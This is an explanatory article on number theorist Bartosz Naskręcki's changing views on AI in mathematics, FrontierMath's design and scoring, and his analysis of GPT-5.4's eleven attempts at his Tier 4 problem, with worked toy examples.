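# Bartosz Naskręcki's change of view on AI and mathematics after GPT-5.4 solved his problem

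## Who Naskręcki is and how FrontierMath tests a model

Bartosz Naskręcki is a Polish number theorist who wrote one of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of several hundred hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. In a July 2025 university press release, carried by Research in Poland (2025), he said that AI was "still like a very advanced calculator" and did not understand deep mathematics. On 5 March 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved his problem in one of eleven attempts, he wrote on X that he was "deeply impressed" and that the solution felt "almost human". The Indian broadcaster NDTV and other outlets reported his change of view.

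The weight Naskręcki's change of mind deserves depends partly on what he already knew about mathematics and AI, and partly on what counts as solving a FrontierMath problem.

### Naskręcki's work and posts

Naskręcki works in arithmetic algebraic geometry, which studies the points with whole-number or fractional coordinates on shapes described by polynomial equations. Many of his papers concern elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. His curriculum vitae lists a 2020 paper with Nuno Freitas and Michael Stoll as his most important work. The paper studies a variant of the equation in Fermat's last theorem, xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, with exponents 2, 3 and n in place of three equal ones, and focuses on the case n = 11. On the side, he works in crystallography, where he and his co-authors apply topology to regular arrangements in space. The problem he wrote for FrontierMath belongs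 to his main field.

He finished his doctoral studies in 2014 at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, his native city, and then held research posts in Bayreuth and Bristol. He has been an assistant professor at Adam Mickiewicz since October 2014. Ten years later the rector appointed him vice-dean for development and international cooperation at the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science, for a term that runs until 30 September 2028, according to the faculty's bulletin (Wydział Matematyki i Informatyki UAM, *Informator Wydziałowy*, 2024).

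His work on AI is more recent. Since 2024 he has had a grant to use deep learning and generative techniques in mathematical research, so he was already working with AI when he compared it with a calculator in the summer of 2025. He belongs to the quantum informatics team of his university's AI centre. He is also a researcher at the Centre for Credible AI in Warsaw, which Warsaw University of Technology opened on 1 June 2025 to develop AI systems that people can inspect, control and verify. The centre's staff page lists his subjects as generative models, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and formal methods in mathematics and programming. He still held the Poznań and Warsaw posts in September 2026, when Nauka w Polsce's *Karpacz/ Ekspert o rozwiązaniu problemu Naviera-Stokesa* (2026) introduced him as an expert on AI in mathematics. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Mathematical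 discoveries in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that he and the American number theorist Ken Ono wrote a commentary on AI and mathematical discovery for the journal *Nature Physics*.

He has also done paid work for Epoch AI. When xAI commissioned a study of its model Grok 4, Epoch AI contracted with Naskręcki and the mathematician Greta Panova to use the model and give their impressions, which appear in *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. Epoch AI kept editorial control of the study. Mathematicians who wrote the hardest FrontierMath problems could also earn money. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, they received $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's model o4-mini could not solve. Naskręcki's problem met that condition, since no model solved it before March 2026. Any such fee would have come indirectly from OpenAI,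 which financed the benchmark and whose model later solved the problem. But the fee rewarded problems that a model could not solve, so it gave the mathematicians little incentive to welcome a solution.

### The benchmark and its four tiers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. Epoch AI, a non-profit, built FrontierMath because existing mathematical benchmarks had become too easy. More than 70 mathematicians contributed, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models. Epoch AI announced the project in November 2024.

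The problems come in four tiers of difficulty. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* the first three run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. When GPT-5.4 took the test there were 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI had published twelve of the 350 as samples, two of them from Tier 4, which left 48 private problems in the hardest tier. All Tier 4 scores from that time are shares of these 48. (A revision in June 2026 cut Tier 4 to 43 problems.)

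*AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's description of the Tier 4 problems as "short-term research projects by professors and postdocs". Epoch AI estimates that problems at the upper end of FrontierMath take a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several days, but Naskręcki told Science in Poland's *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass* that even a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to find an approach to such a problem. Tier 4 problems are not open problems, although they are called "research-level". Each problem's author already has the answer and a written solution, which is thirteen pages long in Naskręcki's case, and a model succeeds by arriving at the same answer. Epoch AI keeps unanswered questions in a separate collection, Open Problems, and the strongest version of GPT-5.4 solved none of those in March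 2026.

Mathematicians finished Tier 4 in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025, at a meeting that Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* announced as a two-day retreat. Each participant was to bring a problem that depended on a technique from their own research. About thirty mathematicians worked in small groups by subject, tried their problems on the best models then available, and reworked or dropped those that the models solved too easily. A judge for each field assessed the results; Ono judged number theory and Ravi Vakil of Stanford judged algebraic geometry. Tier 4 therefore consists of problems selected because the models of spring 2025 failed on them. This selection partly explains the low scores that summer, which are weaker evidence of the models' ability in mathematics generally than the percentages might suggest.

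### Why the answers are large and the problems secret

Every FrontierMath problem has one definite answer that a computer can check, often a whole number, sometimes another exact object such as an algebraic expression. This makes grading easy and keeps a grader's opinion out of it. But a lucky guess would score as well as a full solution, so the problem writers had to make guessing impractical. Naskręcki told Science in Poland that "the answer was supposed to be a very large number," so that a model could not hit on it by accident.

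When the answer to a problem is a small number, a model can get it right without solving the problem, as happened in the study of Grok 4. A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks how many attempts a snail needs to be certain of crossing a board with hidden monsters. The answer is 3. Grok 4 tried the problem ten times and never found a valid strategy, but it answered 3 several times. A grader who checked only the number would have passed those attempts.

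Requiring a large answer guards against lucky guesses. It protects less well against a model that works out small cases, spots a formula and applies it to the large case without knowing why the formula holds. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, a 2026 paper on using proofs to test models, acknowledges that benchmark authors guard against guesswork, but says it is not obvious how far a test of final answers measures reasoning, however hard the problems are. To tell whether a model reasoned its way to a particular correct answer, someone has to read what it wrote.

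Another danger is that a model may have seen a problem and its solution in training and simply reproduce the solution. Companies train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, so Epoch AI asked Naskręcki for a completely new problem with no solution online. To keep the problems secret, the Tier 4 authors signed a nondisclosure agreement. Scientific American reports that it allowed them to discuss the problems only through the messaging app Signal, for fear that a language model might scan ordinary e-mail and learn from it. Polskie Radio's *Polish mathematician helps craft ultra-hard exam to test AI's limits* (2025) says they used incognito mode for the same reason when they tried out drafts on commercial models. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot look at the problem that GPT-5.4 solved.

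Unlike other AI developers, OpenAI has access to part of the secret benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems of the original set, and that many contributors had not known of OpenAI's role. OpenAI also supported the work on Tier 4. The held-out problems are those that Epoch AI keeps from OpenAI, along with their solutions.

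### One run, step by step

A run is one independent attempt by a model to solve a problem. The model starts with no memory of earlier attempts, and the run ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the procedure in force in March 2026.

Epoch AI sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the problem and the type of answer expected, such as an integer. The model can reason at any length and run Python programs, each for at most 30 seconds on ordinary hardware. It receives only what a program prints, and nothing carries over between programs, so a list of numbers computed in one must be copied or recomputed in the next. The prompt names eight add-on libraries, including tools for finite fields, p-adic numbers and symbolic algebra. The list does not include Magma or SageMath, the large systems that number theorists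 commonly use, and the prompt offers no web search. The time limit restricts brute force, so the model has to do much of the mathematics before it computes anything.

The allowance is a number of tokens, units of text that are each about a word or part of one. It covers both what the model reads and what it writes. At 660,000 tokens, the model must submit an answer in its next message, even if it hasn't finished. At 1,000,000 tokens, the length of several long novels, the run stops, and a model that hasn't submitted an answer gets no points.

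The model submits a short Python function named "answer", which takes no input and returns the result. It need not write out every digit of a huge number; it can submit code that calculates the number, as long as that code also finishes within 30 seconds. Epoch AI runs the function and compares the result with the author's answer. A match earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, with no partial credit (Our World in Data, *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models*, 2026).

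Epoch AI asks the model to explain its reasoning before it submits an answer, but the explanation doesn't affect the score. A run that gets all the theory right but makes a mistake in the last multiplication therefore scores 0, while one that reaches the right number through a flawed argument scores 1.

In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget from 100,000 to one million because more and more models were running out. Comparing results from the summer of 2025 with those from March 2026 therefore means comparing older models on a smaller budget with newer models on a larger one, although Epoch AI did rerun some of the better recent models under the new limit. Polish press reports from August 2025 mention a million tokens and a limit of three hours per problem, but Epoch AI's description has no such time limit. The system of AI agents described in *AI co-mathematician* solved 23 of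 the 48 private Tier 4 problems with its own tools and no cap on tokens, so its 48% is not directly comparable with scores from the standard procedure.

### Repeated runs and pass@10

A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can take quite different routes. A score based on one run per problem therefore depends somewhat on chance. Epoch AI sometimes runs a model several times on each problem and reports the share of problems it solved at least once. With ten runs, this figure is called pass@10.

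A model's pass@10 can be well above its score in a typical single run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on an earlier comparison of models, gives a small example. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro attempted the 48 problems twice and solved six, or 13%, each time. Four of the six were the same in both runs, so it solved eight different problems in total, and its pass@2 was 17%.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the organisation ran GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting ten additional times on Tier 4 and obtained a pass@10 of 38% (18 of 48 problems). The model solved Naskręcki's problem in one of those ten runs. Naskręcki later analysed the ten runs and the first one, eleven attempts in all, in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*. A different version, GPT-5.4 Pro, also scored 38% on Tier 4 without needing ten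 tries per problem, but it was not the version that solved Naskręcki's problem.

If a model solves a problem with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in ten runs, which is what pass@10 counts, is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem in one of eleven runs, and at that rate the chance is about 61%. Epoch AI could identify the correct run by comparing it with Naskręcki's answer, but a mathematician who put an unsolved question to the same model eleven times would have no answer to compare the runs with.

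## What he said about AI before March 2026

Naskręcki had been speaking and writing about AI in mathematics for more than a year when GPT-5.4 solved his problem. The calculator remark, which appeared in a university press release in July 2025, is the most dismissive of his known statements from that time. About a month earlier he had compared the newest models to specialised assistants, and a few weeks after the release he predicted that they would solve most of FrontierMath's hardest problems within three years.

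### New arguments and specialised assistants

Around the beginning of 2025, Naskręcki wrote a description of a research project for students, *Eksperymentalne wsparcie tworzenia nowej matematyki z wykorzystaniem metod generatywnych i uczenia maszynowego* (roughly, "experimental support for creating new mathematics with generative methods and machine learning"). He thought it very likely that AI would deeply influence mathematics, for two reasons. Researchers had already used machine learning to find patterns in data about knots, nilpotent semigroups (a type of algebraic structure) and elliptic curves, his own subject. They could also use large language models to generate what he called "truly new mathematical arguments". He compared this kind of exploration to Go and chess, and thought it was valuable for problems that otherwise seem solvable only by brute force.

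He also described systems that join a language model to Lean or Coq, languages for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The model proposes a proof and the checker accepts or rejects it, so these systems can produce new mathematics that nobody has to take on trust. He thought the hardest parts were making suitable training data and understanding how a field's objects and proofs relate to one another.

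By June 2025, a month after the Berkeley meeting, he had posted the slides of a talk online, titled *Reasoning with AI* (2025). In them he called the recent jump in the quality of reasoning models "very clear". One technique he presented was the process reward model, a program that grades each step of another model's reasoning during training. Grading the steps reduces the reward for a lucky guess, and Naskręcki wrote that it teaches AI "how to think".

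Another of his examples was AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry. A symbolic engine derives every consequence it can from the given diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model adds a construction, such as an extra point, and the engine tries again. The system repeats this until it has a solution, which for one problem from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad took 109 logical steps. The engine does work that a calculator might do, while the language model supplies the extra constructions, which human solvers usually regard as the inventive part of a geometry proof.

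Naskręcki wrote that the new models were practically becoming a tool for building mathematics and that one could have a "real discussion" with them. He thought using them was as convenient as having "an assistant with very specialized qualifications". He said OpenAI's o4-mini in particular was "already doing very well" at generating solutions from the latest mathematics.

He also said that models could not yet combine two completely separate areas of mathematics or find a meaningful generalisation, and that most of the conjectures they proposed were quite limited. But he expected a reasoning model to prove some serious conjecture completely by 2028, and he expected developers to build models that would make conjectures on their own and settle them formally. On a slide about mathematics after AI, he wrote "It's the idea that counts!" and said that finding patterns and filling in known results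 would be easy.

### The calculator remark

In an Adam Mickiewicz University press release, which Research in Poland carried on 29 July 2025, Naskręcki said that AI "is still like a very advanced calculator" and that it "can perform complex calculations, but it does not understand deep mathematics". He also called his selection for the FrontierMath team proof that Polish mathematicians remained world-class and that "our skills cannot be replaced by machines".

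The university's press office goes further in its own words, which the release does not put in quotation marks. It says that Naskręcki had "proved that AI is still just more advanced calculator", that human expertise in mathematics remained "irreplaceable", and that abstract thinking and innovation were "still uniquely human abilities". The release also includes forecasts by other mathematicians, but none by Naskręcki. Igor Pak, for example, suggested that AI might be unable to solve some of the problems for up to 50 years.

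The English remark may be a translation, though no Polish original has been found, so it is unwise to read much into single words such as "still" or "like". English versions of an interview he gave in Polish the following month differ considerably. Science in Poland translated him as saying that a model that solved most of the benchmark would be "a truly good mathematician". Polskie Radio, summarising the same interview, wrote that such systems could be called "reasonably capable mathematical reasoners", which is much fainter praise.

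Another quotation often appears with the remark. *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem* (2026), an enthusiastic article on the pro-technology website Garry's List, quotes Naskręcki as saying that mathematical reasoning requires "creativity, intuition and the ability to connect seemingly unrelated concepts", which machines still lacked. The article gives no source, and the quotation is in neither the July release nor the August interview. He may well have said it, since his slides make a similar point about separate areas of mathematics. But without a known date or occasion, it is poor evidence of what he thought in 2025.

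His three sentences in the release make different kinds of claims. "This shows" refers to the models' test scores, which are a matter of record. His claim that AI does not understand deep mathematics is a contestable interpretation of those scores, because a zero on a problem doesn't show whether the model lacked the idea or made an arithmetic mistake. As the release presents it, Naskręcki based his claim that machines cannot replace mathematicians' skills on the organisers' decision to invite him, one of only five Europeans, to help write the test, rather than on the scores. The invitation is evidence of his standing among mathematicians but little evidence of what machines can do.

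The remark also contrasts with what his colleague Ken Ono had told Scientific American shortly before, that it was "a grave mistake" to say that general AI would never come and that "it's just a computer". Naskręcki did not go that far in July, although his university's phrase "just more advanced calculator" came close. The two men published a commentary in *Nature Physics* later in 2025. Adam Mickiewicz University summarised it as a discussion of how AI automates proofs and supports scholars' creativity, and of the part academic mathematicians should play in its responsible use.

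### Where the 6.3% came from

The university's release misreports the scores. It describes FrontierMath as a set of 350 problems, then states that the best model, o4-mini, could solve only 6.3% of "the problems". A reader would conclude that o4-mini had failed on about 94% of the whole benchmark.

Dividing 22 by 350 also gives 6.3%, so the arithmetic doesn't reveal the error, but the scores Epoch AI published in its study of Grok 4 do. On Tiers 1 to 3, Grok 4 scored 12% in one run and 14% in another, ahead of every model Epoch AI had run except o4-mini. Those tiers had 290 private problems, so a model at Grok 4's level would have solved between 35 and 41 of them. If o4-mini did at least as well, it solved far more than 22 problems, even without counting Tier 4.

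According to the same study, AI models had together solved three of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at the time of writing. That is 6.25%, which rounds to 6.3%. Counting all 50 Tier 4 problems would not produce that figure, since three solutions would give 6% and four would give 8%. The press office almost certainly took o4-mini's score on the hardest tier and applied it to the whole benchmark.

The release also lists xAI among the companies whose systems had not solved any problems at the highest level. This soon needed correcting, because Epoch AI found that xAI's Grok 4 had solved one. Grok 4 was only a few weeks old, so the university may have used earlier results. In August Naskręcki spoke of four solved problems out of 50.

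The mix-up matters because o4-mini's success rate on the whole benchmark was probably at least twice what the release suggests. The low figure applies only to Tier 4, whose authors had screened their problems against models such as o4-mini. Naskręcki had helped write that tier and must have known which problems the score covered. The university wrote the sentence with the wrong total, but his remark comes directly after the scores and is more persuasive because of them.

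### What he found when he used Grok 4

Naskręcki's paid comments on Grok 4 date from about the same time as the release and are much more specific. He and Greta Panova used the standard version of the model, not the more powerful Grok 4 Heavy. Both had long experience using language models for mathematics.

His verdict on Grok 4's proofs was close to his calculator remark. Epoch AI reports that the model tended to give very short answers and that, even when Naskręcki got it to justify a conclusion, he found the reasoning "full of gaps". It could also write convincing proofs that were wrong, which he considered a serious problem because a working mathematician may follow such a proof a long way before finding the mistake. When a problem became very hard, the model searched in many directions with "no clear policy or strategizing", and he wanted a way to step in and steer it. Both mathematicians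 judged its proofs inadequate for research.

He spoke warmly of Grok 4's other abilities. He asked it to explain how to compute the étale cohomology of curves, a technique that assigns algebraic invariants to curves even over finite number systems, where ordinary geometric pictures fail. The model collected the relevant steps from the literature, and he thought the result would be a great starting point for a researcher new to the field. He also asked for the Čech cohomology of a torus, which measures the holes in a doughnut-shaped surface by covering it with overlapping patches and recording how they fit together. He called this "not super hard" but "particularly involved", and Grok 4 pieced it together after consulting the web.

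A third task, from his own field, concerned the Mordell–Weil group of an elliptic curve over a function field. This group consists of the curve's points whose coordinates are built from polynomials instead of ordinary fractions, together with a rule for adding points. Working it out is complicated. Grok 4 organised the relevant literature well and included much more of it than Gemini 2.5 Pro or o4-mini-high. Naskręcki said that Grok 4 might become his "go-to model" for a first search in a field, and that it had helped him discover ideas he might otherwise have missed.

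A calculator doesn't find and arrange known methods, but doing so isn't the same as understanding why they work. The gaps he found in the proofs gave him a reason to say the models lacked that understanding. The Grok 4 study therefore supports the second half of his July remark better than the first.

### The August forecast

In August 2025 Naskręcki gave an interview to the Polish Press Agency, and Science in Poland published it in English. Polskie Radio reported on it on 21 August, just over three weeks after the university's release. Research in Poland, the website that had carried the calculator remark, ran the interview on 11 September.

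He now predicted that AI would correctly answer most of the Tier 4 problems within "two to three years", that is, between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028. He believed no single mathematician in the world could solve these problems in full. By his own standard, a model that answered most of them correctly would be a good mathematician.

In August 2025, Naskręcki said that AI was "brilliant at sharp combinations and combining existing knowledge" but could not create new concepts. As an example, he said that no model of the time would figure out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He made no prediction about later models.

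If models came to solve every problem mathematicians set them, he continued, "the last domain left" for humans would be "new, crazy mathematical ideas". Researchers could no longer live off adding details to existing theories. In his view, people's advantage lay in experiences AI did not have, such as taking a walk, reading a book or seeing a play, because these can suggest connections between distant fields. He also said machines still lacked creative problem-solving and slow, deliberate thinking. He thought a scientific career still made sense, but he called the development of AI "a hammer that hits us over the head" and wanted schools to stop training pupils to follow orders.

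In July he claimed that machines could not replace mathematicians' skills, but in August he expected them to soon take over a large part of what mathematicians do. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless in July he meant only the skill of having new ideas, and nothing in the release suggests that he did.

### From a group theory exercise to the February lecture

In October 2025 Naskręcki posted on X that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had solved "Yu Tsumura's 554th problem" and that he expected more such results soon. The problem is an exercise in group theory, the study of sets whose elements can be multiplied and inverted. The task is to prove that if a group is generated by two elements x and y that satisfy xy² = y³x and yx² = x³y, then it contains only the identity element.

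The first relation gives xy²x⁻¹ = y³, so placing x before and x⁻¹ after an even power of y multiplies the exponent by 3/2. Doing this twice to y⁸ gives x²y⁸x⁻² = y¹⁸, and doing it three times gives x³y⁸x⁻³ = y²⁷. But the second relation gives x³ = yx²y⁻¹, so x³y⁸x⁻³ also equals y(x²y⁸x⁻²)y⁻¹, which is y¹⁸. Hence y²⁷ = y¹⁸, and so y⁹ = 1. Applying the same operation twice to y⁴ gives y⁹, which is 1, so y⁴ = 1 as well. Since 9 and 4 have no common factor, y = 1. The second relation then reduces to x² = x³, so x = 1.

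Checking this takes a few minutes, but finding it is harder because one can rewrite the relations in endless ways, most of which lead nowhere. The exercise is much easier than a Tier 4 problem, so GPT-5 Pro's success was only modest evidence about research mathematics. But it was relevant to Naskręcki's complaint in the summer about proofs full of gaps, because the model had to produce a complete argument, since the task supplies the conclusion.

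His last known statement before March 2026 is the abstract of *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI* (2026), a lecture scheduled for 4 February, four weeks before he announced that GPT-5.4 had solved his problem. He wrote that models were "gradually overcoming successive barriers in advanced deduction" and could emulate the work of scientists "to a certain extent". He called them highly effective in some types of reasoning but wrote that they "still fail completely in others", and he promised to explain why. He also planned to discuss whether AI was close to surpassing mathematicians and whether the end of scientific institutions was near, treating both as open questions.

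### The Navier–Stokes bet

Naskręcki later reported making a much bolder forecast in this period, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A question about their solutions was one of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, and OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. Asked afterwards in Nauka w Polsce's *Dr Naskręcki* (2026) whether he had expected the breakthrough so soon, he said that a year earlier he had bet colleagues that the problem would be solved around July 2026, and that he had won. He added that the breakthrough had still surprised him.

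He recalled the bet after the event, and no record of it from 2025 has surfaced. He did not name the colleagues, give the exact terms, or say whether an AI system had to find the solution, though he presumably meant that, since the question was about AI.

If he remembered the date correctly, he made the bet within weeks of the August interview. The two are compatible, because a person can doubt that any current model will prove the Riemann hypothesis and still expect next year's models to settle another famous problem. But the bet is far more daring than his slides of June 2025, which allowed until 2028 for a serious conjecture to be settled. It is also hard to square with his March 2026 post about GPT-5.4's attempts on his problem, reproduced by Garry's List, in which he wrote that progress "goes far beyond my expectations from last year". Someone who seriously expected a Millennium Prize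 problem to be solved by July should not have been so surprised by a solved benchmark problem in March. He may have made the bet half in jest, or he may remember it as bolder than it was. The slides and the August interview are better evidence of what he expected in 2025, because they date from that year.

### How sceptical he was by the end of 2025

Naskręcki's forecasts of AI progress were on the optimistic side. In June 2025 he predicted a major proof by 2028, in August he expected Tier 4 to last two to three years, and in October he expected more results like GPT-5 Pro's. Pak, in the same release as the calculator remark, thought the hardest problems might last 50 years.

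He was fairly consistent in his doubts about what the existing models could do. In June he wrote that they could not generalise or link separate fields. In the summer he found their proofs unreliable, and in August he denied that they could create new concepts. His statement that AI "does not understand deep mathematics" is consistent with these doubts, but his comparison of AI to a calculator does not fit how he had recently described the same generation of models, as specialised assistants with whom one could hold a real discussion. The comparison reads like a simplification for a press release celebrating human mathematicians.

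In the project description for students, he had credited language models with "truly new" arguments, but in August he held that they only recombined what was already known. He could believe both, because a new argument need not contain a new concept. The distinction is a fine one, though, and he did not explain how he would recognise a new concept if a model produced one. FrontierMath could not have settled the matter, because whoever wrote each problem had already found the ideas that lead to its answer. He expected a model to solve his own problem one day, probably by 2028, and it could do so without inventing anything.

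## His problem and GPT-5.4's eleven attempts

As of March 2026, Naskręcki could not show anyone the problem that GPT-5.4 solved, because Epoch AI was still using it to test models. He has described it in general terms, and in the eleven-run report he described how far the model got in each attempt without revealing the mathematics. The report is the best evidence of how GPT-5.4 failed ten times and succeeded once, but it contains several wrong figures, and one of its main conclusions conflicts with its data.

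### What he has made public

The problem comes from arithmetic algebraic geometry. Naskręcki says the solver has to find a number for each algebraic object that meets certain conditions, then add the numbers exactly. The total is a large integer. He has not said what the objects are, though Garry's List reports that the problem draws on Galois theory, which studies the symmetries among the solutions of a polynomial equation. The model could check its ideas by brute force for small values of the problem's parameter, but the question was about a value too large for that.

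Like every Tier 4 author, Naskręcki knew the answer before he set the question. In August 2025 he told Science in Poland that the problem was "essentially my buried scientific work". According to Garry's List, he had proved the underlying result about eight years before GPT-5.4 solved the problem, in a paper he never published. For FrontierMath he turned the result into a question with a single numerical answer and made it harder.

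His statements about the problem's age vary. Polskie Radio reported in August 2025 that he had put 15 years of research into it, but in his post of March 2026 he wrote that he had "curated" the task for about 20 years. A biography for a talk he gave in May 2026 lists a prize for a student paper in 2010 and a doctorate in 2014, so 20 years would cover his whole mathematical education. The figure makes sense as the time he spent acquiring the knowledge behind the problem. He had solved the problem by about 2018, so it had not gone unsolved for two decades, and in 2025 he finished the version that GPT-5.4 later attempted.

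### Making it harder in Berkeley

According to the bulletin of his faculty, Wydział Matematyki i Informatyki UAM, he travelled to Berkeley for Epoch AI's symposium from 16 to 21 May 2025. Epoch AI wanted participants to work with colleagues in neighbouring fields to strengthen the problems they had brought against the methods AI models were using at the time.

The mathematicians worked in groups of six and competed to find questions that they could answer but OpenAI's o4-mini could not. By April 2025 the model could solve about 20% of the problems in the easier tiers, according to Scientific American. On the first day Ken Ono gave it a question that he thought experts in number theory would regard as open and suitable for a doctoral student. The model spent two minutes on the related literature, tried a simpler version of the question, and produced a correct solution in about ten minutes.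 Over the weekend the mathematicians found ten questions that o4-mini could not solve.

It is not known whether Naskręcki's problem was one of the ten or was already finished when he arrived. He tested it on o4-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer, and Garry's List reports that he deliberately added stumbling blocks. A problem passed the testing only if solving it took at least one idea that the models of May 2025 did not readily come up with. GPT-5.4 came out ten months later, and nobody had adjusted the problem to make it difficult for that model.

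### The seven steps of his solution

For the eleven-run report Naskręcki divided his 13-page solution into seven steps, S1 to S7, and described only the role of each.

The solver first finds a relevant structure of lower dimension (S1), much as one might study a solid through its flat cross-sections. The solver then computes an invariant of the objects (S2), a number that stays the same however one writes an object down. Next, the solver must recognise that the objects belong to a special class (S3). Naskręcki doesn't name the class, but mathematicians often take this kind of step because once they know that a shape belongs to a well-studied family, they can apply every theorem about it.

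In S4 the solver derives explicit auxiliary objects from the original ones, and in S5 expresses the desired count using data about the auxiliary objects. This replaces a hard counting problem with a more manageable one. The problem's conditions allow only some combinations, which the solver works out in S6. In S7 the solver uses a symmetry to cancel much of the remaining calculation.

Several of the steps depend on earlier ones. A counting formula is useless without the auxiliary objects it refers to, and a cancellation over the whole family can give a wrong total if the solver misjudges which objects belong to the family.

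### A toy example of cancellation

A much simpler example than Naskręcki's problem shows how symmetry can replace a long count. The elliptic curve y² = x³ + x + 1 can be studied modulo 5, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 5. Then x and y can each be only 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the solutions are easy to count by hand.

For x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the right-hand side equals 1, 3, 1, 1 and 4 modulo 5. The squares modulo 5 are 0, 1 and 4, so x = 1 gives no solution. Each of the other four values of x gives two values of y, for a total of eight solutions. Mathematicians add one "point at infinity" to every elliptic curve, so this curve has nine points.

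Replacing y² with 2y² gives a new curve, 2y² = x³ + x + 1, which number theorists call a twist of the first. Modulo 5, the left-hand side can only be 0, 2 or 3, so x = 1 now gives two solutions and the other values give none. With its point at infinity, the twist has 3 points, so the two curves have 12 points in total.

One can predict this total without counting. Every non-zero number modulo 5 is either a square or twice a square, but not both. So if the right-hand side is non-zero at x, then x gives two solutions on one of the curves and none on the other. If it is zero, x gives one solution on each. Either way, x contributes two points to the pair, so the five values of x contribute ten. The two points at infinity bring the total to 2(5 + 1) = 12.

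The same argument works for any prime p greater than 3, with a suitable multiplier in place of 2, and the total is always 2(p + 1). For p = 1,000,003, the formula gives a total of 2,000,008 points for a curve and its twist, so there is no need to count the points on either.

This saves more work for a whole family of curves. Modulo 5, there are 20 equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b that define elliptic curves. The twist of each can be rewritten as another equation in the same family, so curves with more than six points balance curves with fewer. The 20 curves therefore have 20 × 6 = 120 points in total. But the argument fails if a problem's conditions include a curve but exclude its twist. A solver has to know exactly which objects qualify before relying on the symmetry, which is why S6 comes before S7 in Naskręcki's solution.

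### What the model submitted

All eleven runs began in much the same way. In the first 20% to 30% of its tokens, GPT-5.4 recognised an algebraic structure, computed a key quantity, tried small values of the parameter by brute force, and worked out how two natural ways of counting solutions were related. The runs then diverged. In seven, the model tried to break the object into simpler components. In five it used tools from analytic number theory, in five it reasoned about the space of possible parameters, in five it sorted the auxiliary objects into types to find which qualified, and in three it extrapolated from small cases. Most runs combined two or three of these approaches.

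The Python function that a model submits can either calculate the answer or return a number the model has chosen. Naskręcki counts six submissions as code, meaning that the model had an algorithm for the answer, and one of these was correct. In three other runs the model returned a numerical estimate, and in the other two it returned zero.

The three estimates were too high by 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.4%. Naskręcki suspects that the model overestimated how many objects satisfied the conditions. The same mistake is possible in the toy example. Of the 25 equations y² = x³ + ax + b modulo 5, five do not define elliptic curves because the curve has a sharp point or crosses itself. A solver who forgot to exclude them would multiply 25 by 6 and get 150 instead of 120.

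The two answers of zero came from a conceptual error. One component of the answer vanishes, and the model took this to mean that no objects satisfied the conditions. In the toy example, one curve has three points more than the average of six and the other has three fewer. These differences add up to zero, but the curves still have 12 points in total. Run 3, one of the two that ended in zero, was also the only failed run in which the model partly found the cancellation in S7, so it may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a real cancellation.

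Comparing the answers would not have helped anyone pick out the correct one. People often run a model repeatedly and take the most common answer, but here zero came up twice and the correct number once. The three estimates were within half a percentage point of one another, and someone who didn't know the answer might well have taken their closeness as a sign that they were nearly right.

### How far the failed runs got

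For each run, Naskręcki marks every step as fully found, partly found or missed. The marks add up as follows.

| Step | Fully found | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: lower-dimensional structure | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| S2: key invariant | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| S3: special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| S4: auxiliary objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| S5: counting formula | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| S6: which combinations qualify | 3 | 4 | 4 |
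| S7: cancellation by symmetry | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The successful run accounts for one full mark in every row. No failed run fully found S3, S5 or S7. Naskręcki calls S7 the bottleneck, and the model missed that step most often. But run 9, the best failed run, also found only part of S3 and S5, so finding the cancellation alone might not have been enough to solve the problem.

He also writes that every attempt uncovered "substantial fragments" of the solution. This overstates the model's progress in runs 2, 8 and 10, when it found only parts of the first two steps. Those steps overlap with the initial steps common to all eleven runs.

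The report's abstract makes the related claim that the attempts together cover most of the solution. This is trivially true if the successful run is included, since that run covers all of it, so the ten failures are a better test. If a full step scores one point and a partial step half a point, the best scores from any failed run on each step add up to 5.5 out of 7. Run 9 scored 5 on its own, and the other nine failures add only half a point, from run 3 on S7. The other failed runs therefore mostly found less of what run 9 found, rather than different parts of the solution.

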